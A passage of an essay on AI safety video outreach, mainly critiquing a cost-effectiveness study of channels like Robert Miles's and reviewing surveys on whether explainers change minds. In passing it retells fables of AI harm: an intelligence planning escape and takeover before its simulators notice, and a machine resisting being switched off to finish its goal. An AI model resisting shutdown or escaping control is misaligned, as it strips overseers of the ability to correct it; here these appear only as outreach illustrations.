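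Rational Animations, a team that makes animated explainers, has stayed closer to fables. Two of its videos adapt stories by Yudkowsky. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* replaces the paperclip maximizer with a wishing device. Someone asks it to get their mother out of a burning building, and it does so by blowing up the building. The wish is a misspecified goal, but the device has no ambitions and hides nothing, so of the five steps only the harm without malice remains. In *That Alien Message*, humans play the machine's role. They discover that slow-witted aliens are simulating their world, and they think so much faster than the aliens that they can plan their escape before the aliens notice. This is a vivid version of steps 3 and 4, and like Lantz's game it puts the audience on the side of the intelligence that takes over.

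### What does a dollar buy?

Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to compare channels like these. Marcus Abramovitch chose grants for Manifund, a funding website that Austin Chen helped to run. In his introduction to the study, Chen said that videos on AI safety were among the site's most popular projects and that he wanted better estimates of their impact. The two hoped to do for AI safety what GiveWell, a charity evaluator, does for global health. Their unit was the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

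quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

- Length is the length of the video in minutes, and the share watched is the part that an average viewer sees. Abramovitch assumed 33 per cent unless a creator sent him real figures.
- Qa is the quality of the audience. It is 1 for a person chosen at random from the whole world, and higher for people with more influence or at a turning point in their careers.
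- Qf is the fidelity of the message, or how well the video gets something important across. It is 1 for the average video by Robert Miles. If you would swap two minutes of another video for one of his, that video scores 0.5.
- Qm is the alignment of the message with what the person doing the sum wants people to hear, from −1 for the exact opposite to 1 for a perfect match.

Dividing the result by the cost gives a score per dollar. Costs included the value of unpaid work, because otherwise creators could improve their scores by not paying themselves.

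Abramovitch chose Miles as the reference "somewhat arbitrarily" and was looking for a better one. He gave every other channel a fidelity of 0.5 or less, so a minute of Miles's videos counted for at least as much as two minutes of any other channel's before he accounted for the audience.

For Miles himself, Abramovitch estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes. He knew of about $300,000 in grants, but Miles had been making videos for roughly ten years, so he assumed $100,000 a year, or $1 million altogether. He put the quality of Miles's audience at 12. The fidelity is 1 by definition. The remaining factor must also be about 1, because another creator, whose channel had an overall quality score of 0.2, complained that this was 60 times lower than Miles's, and 60 × 0.2 is 12. So:

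31.6 million / $1 million = 31.6 viewer-minutes per dollar

31.6 × 12 × 1 × 1 ≈ 379 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar

Rational Animations received an audience score of 4. If Miles's viewers had scored the same, his result would have been:

31.6 × 4 × 1 × 1 ≈ 126

According to Abramovitch and Chen, good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. Changing one subjective number would move Miles's figure from above that range to below it.

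Miles then corrected the other numbers. He had first asked for money in about 2018 and, as far as he could tell, had received only about $300,000. People had watched his channel for 46.4 million minutes, not 31.6 million. The study also left out his videos for Computerphile, which he estimated people had watched for another 97.3 million minutes. The table shows how much these choices matter.

| What is counted | Viewer-minutes | Cost | Score with Qa = 12 | Score with Qa = 4 |
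|---|---|---|---|---|
| The study's estimate | 31.6 million | $1 million | 379 | 126 |
| His channel's real viewing time | 46.4 million | $1 million | 557 | 186 |
| His channel, grants only | 46.4 million | $300,000 | 1,856 | 619 |
| His channel and Computerphile, grants only | 143.7 million | $300,000 | 5,747 | 1,916 |

All the rows are for Miles's videos, yet the highest score is about 45 times the lowest. The second row is probably the fairest to the study's method. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include the income Miles had given up, which is a real cost even if no funder paid it. The last row also assigns no cost to Computerphile's filming, editing and existing audience. But Miles had spent some of his grants on other projects, so even $300,000 may overstate what the videos cost.

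### Is a viewer worth twelve strangers?

Abramovitch and Chen compared their results with other ways of buying attention. Paying people the average world income of about $6 an hour to watch videos would buy 10 viewer-minutes per dollar. Promoting existing videos on YouTube or running a Super Bowl advertisement would each buy about 8. They raised the advertisement's figure to 24 because most Super Bowl viewers are American.

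Miles's unadjusted 31.6 is only three or four times as good as these alternatives, so most of his lead comes from the factor of 12. The adjustments also weren't consistent. Abramovitch defended the factor by pointing out that average income in the United States is about seven times the world average, and suggested valuing viewers in roughly that way. But the study multiplied the Super Bowl audience by only 3. Using 7 would raise the advertisement from 24 to about 56, which is still well below Miles's 379.

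The factor of 12 came largely from an informal poll. Over three days, Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or who their favourite was. In the study he wrote that essentially everyone had named Miles first, but he later said that everyone had. Three people told him they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos, though in the study he wrote "at least partially". Abramovitch found the result surprising given Miles's modest view counts, and thought the factor should perhaps be much higher.

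He met about 46 of the 50 at Mox, a shared workspace in San Francisco, or at a local social event called Taco Tuesday. The other four were acquaintances in AI safety whom he messaged. This sociable crowd, in the city with the most AI companies, is far more likely than most people to have watched a video about AI alignment. He also asked them about YouTubers, so they had no chance to name a book, a friend or Tim Urban.

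The three careers are still better evidence of influence than any number of views. Three out of 50 people is 6 per cent, while at most 1.2 per cent of people in the 2023 survey could have named Miles, if its published table was complete. The two results don't contradict each other, because someone whose career is partly due to Miles might not list him among their four main influences.

The larger problem is that the audience factor should measure how many of Miles's viewers become useful to AI safety, but the poll shows only that people interested in AI safety have usually watched him. If a field had 1,000 workers and all of them had watched a channel with a million viewers, everyone in the field would name the channel. But only one in a thousand of its viewers would work in the field, and some of those would have started before they saw it.

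Michaël Trazzi, whose podcast The Inside View and short TikTok clips had both received very low quality scores, had a simpler explanation for the poll. In the comments under the study, he argued that people think of Miles first mainly because he was the earliest AI safety YouTuber and one of the few who show their faces. For years Miles had been almost the only person who fitted that description, whereas Rational Animations is a team. Trazzi thought a threefold difference between their audiences was too much.

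Miles's early start is a good explanation of why everyone mentioned him in the poll, but his influence was still real. If somebody changed career in 2019 because only one channel explained the subject, that channel deserves the credit. Trazzi's point is a reason not to use the poll to predict the value of Miles's next video, since viewers now have many more channels to choose from.

### Trazzi's corrections, and counting actions

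Trazzi also found that the study's viewing time for his TikTok clips was about a tenth of the true figure, partly because Abramovitch had asked for minutes and Trazzi had sent only views. They also disagreed about the cost. Trazzi counted the four weeks his grant paid for, at $2,000 a week, while Abramovitch counted all 13 weeks of work, for a total of $26,000. With Abramovitch's cost and Trazzi's 4.15 million minutes, the clips produced 160 viewer-minutes per dollar before any adjustment for quality, compared with 18 in the study.

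Trazzi had similar doubts about a podcast by the Future of Life Institute. The study credited it with 17 million views for $500,000, but those views were for the institute's whole channel, and about 12 million came from three films on autonomous weapons and nuclear war. Trazzi counted roughly one million for the podcast itself. He also said that people watched only about 12 per cent of his own most popular podcasts, not the assumed 33 per cent. Abramovitch accepted that the podcast figure was very uncertain but was unwilling to wait for perfect data before publishing.

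Other readers questioned whether minutes were the right thing to count. Jeff Kaufman said he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one, although the long version would produce more viewer-minutes. Michael Dickens ranked the channels by views per dollar, and Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, compared with 7 for Miles and 5 for Rational Animations. Abramovitch replied by asking when anybody had last taken action because of a video under a minute long. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel AI Species, agreed with him, pointing out that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short clip because short clips rarely persuade people to do anything.

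Trazzi's answer was to count the actions directly. In May 2025 a small channel called Siliconversations released a video urging viewers to e-mail their political representatives about AI, using a tool built by the campaign group ControlAI. People sent over 2,000 e-mails, and the video had at most 80,000 views:

2,000 / 80,000 = 2.5%

Rational Animations made a video with ControlAI that had 1.4 million views but led to far fewer e-mails than the Siliconversations video. Even 2,000 e-mails would have been only one for every 700 views. Trazzi thought Siliconversations did so well because the whole video was about sending the e-mail, with no general introduction to AI risk and no link hidden in the description. He proposed replacing viewer-minutes in the formula with views multiplied by successful actions per view, and later suggested extra credit for original work such as *Writing Doom*.

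This is a clear improvement if the aim is to get e-mails sent. A commenter called Lilly had compared measuring viewer-minutes to counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents, and an e-mail is at least one step closer to a result. But sending one with ControlAI's tool takes 17 seconds, while changing career can take years. *Universal Paperclips* doesn't ask players to do anything about AI, so it would score zero even if it had prompted a dozen people to start changing career. Trazzi recognised this difficulty and suggested comparing short clips with short clips and podcasts with podcasts, treating the formats as different stages of a funnel.

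### Do explainers change minds?

A video presumably has to make viewers more worried before they act on it. Several people have tried to measure whether videos do this.

In *Effective AI Outreach*, Noah Wilson asked 100 Americans to read one of four short texts about AI risk, with 25 readers for each. Twenty were his friends and relatives, and he recruited the other 80 for $125.71 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The texts covered expert opinions, the danger of machines that take their goals literally, an analogy for superintelligence, and a story about people gradually losing control. Readers spent about three minutes on them. Afterwards, 79 per cent said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, including 21 per cent who were much more concerned, and about 80 per cent were more supportive of regulation.

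The story about gradual loss of control scored highest, averaging 1.88 for increased concern, and the text on literal goals scored lowest, at 1.24. The text on literal goals is the closest of the four to the paperclip parable. It features a genie, King Midas and a machine that resists being switched off so that it can finish designing a power station. The differences in scores could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.179 for concern and 0.400 for regulation), though they would fit the general move from fables to scenarios.

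Wilson considered it definitively shown that short texts can change people's views, and he cited a moderate effect size, Cohen's *f* of 0.228. That number doesn't measure the effect of reading. It measures how much the four groups differed from one another, and it follows directly from the test that found no significant difference:

*f* = √(F × 3 / 96) = √(1.67 × 3 / 96) = 0.228

Here F is the result of the test, 3 is the number of texts minus one, and 96 is the number of readers minus the number of texts. Wilson could not measure the effect of reading because he neither asked people about AI beforehand nor gave another group something unrelated to read. He asked people who had just read a warning whether it had made them more worried, and some, especially any relatives of his, may have said yes because that was plainly the expected answer.

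The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to inform the public through the press, surveys people before and after they see an article or video. Its founder commented under Abramovitch and Chen's study that, on average, 22 per cent of participants changed their minds about whether AI was an existential risk and hadn't changed back later. This figure is more useful than Wilson's because it comes from comparing answers over time and checking whether the effect lasted. The founder then estimated that the group had convinced about 1.8 million people. At 22 per cent, that requires an audience of over 8 million. He based the audience mostly on newspapers' circulation, which he admitted might be too high. Survey participants are there to read the article, but many people who buy a newspaper never open it to that page.

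*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and two-sided discussion at Harvard about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who could be matched across surveys taken before and after the event, the median estimate of the chance that unrestrained AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Those who knew least about the subject moved most, which is encouraging for anyone making introductory material. But these people had chosen to attend, and half of them already put the risk at 50 per cent or more. The study had no comparison group, and nobody yet knows whether the change will last a year.

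Film may not be especially persuasive. *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* compared several ways of presenting the same foreign-policy scenario. An AI-generated video changed people's policy preferences no more than a long plain text did, though both did better than a short text. This result may not apply to films about AI risk like Shepherd's, since the study tested an AI-generated video about foreign policy. If it does, a video's main advantage over a post like Urban's may be that more people will start it.

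Worry doesn't reliably lead to action either. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to produce sustained public mobilisation because people are reluctant to think about death, have a poor grasp of exponential growth, and see no connection to their own lives. The AI 2027 scenario at least includes dates and jobs that people recognise, whereas few viewers will identify with a stamp collector. But a video that leaves the public unmoved can still help recruit researchers, since that takes only a handful of very interested viewers.

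### Looking for the next Robert Miles

Mox proposed a three-month fellowship for 20 video creators, on the grounds that AI safety videos had averaged about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar spent. Abramovitch had said his study shouldn't cause large shifts in funding. His average came from channels that had survived long enough for him to notice them. As one commenter on the study pointed out, a fair estimate for new creators would have to include those who gave up or never found an audience.

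Chen and a colleague then started the Frame Fellowship. *The Quest To Find The Next Big Communicators In AI Safety* explains that they had concluded a shortage of talent was the main obstacle, and that "the next Rob Miles" was first on their list of people to find. The first group met in San Francisco from January to March 2026. The program's advertisement, *The Frame Fellowship*, offered ten storytellers eight weeks of housing, meals, a stipend and production help, with sessions led by Miles and the AI in Context team. The second round drew hundreds of applications for 14 places, including some from award-winning filmmakers and former United Nations staff.

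The audience was also growing. A video by Spartz reached 8 million views in three weeks in autumn 2025. By March 2026, the AI 2027 video had passed 10 million views and the MechaHitler video 3 million, according to Messinger and Floyd. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that AI safety groups were backing influencers' videos. It also reported that popular anger at AI companies was bringing these groups new allies on the left and right, many of whom didn't share the groups' most extreme fears.

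One proposal on Manifund was for a $14,800 study of what viewers were learning from these videos. The budget was less than a tenth of what 80,000 Hours spent on its first video. The plan was to show videos to paid participants, test whether they became curious enough to learn more, and have trained raters score about 50 videos for accuracy.
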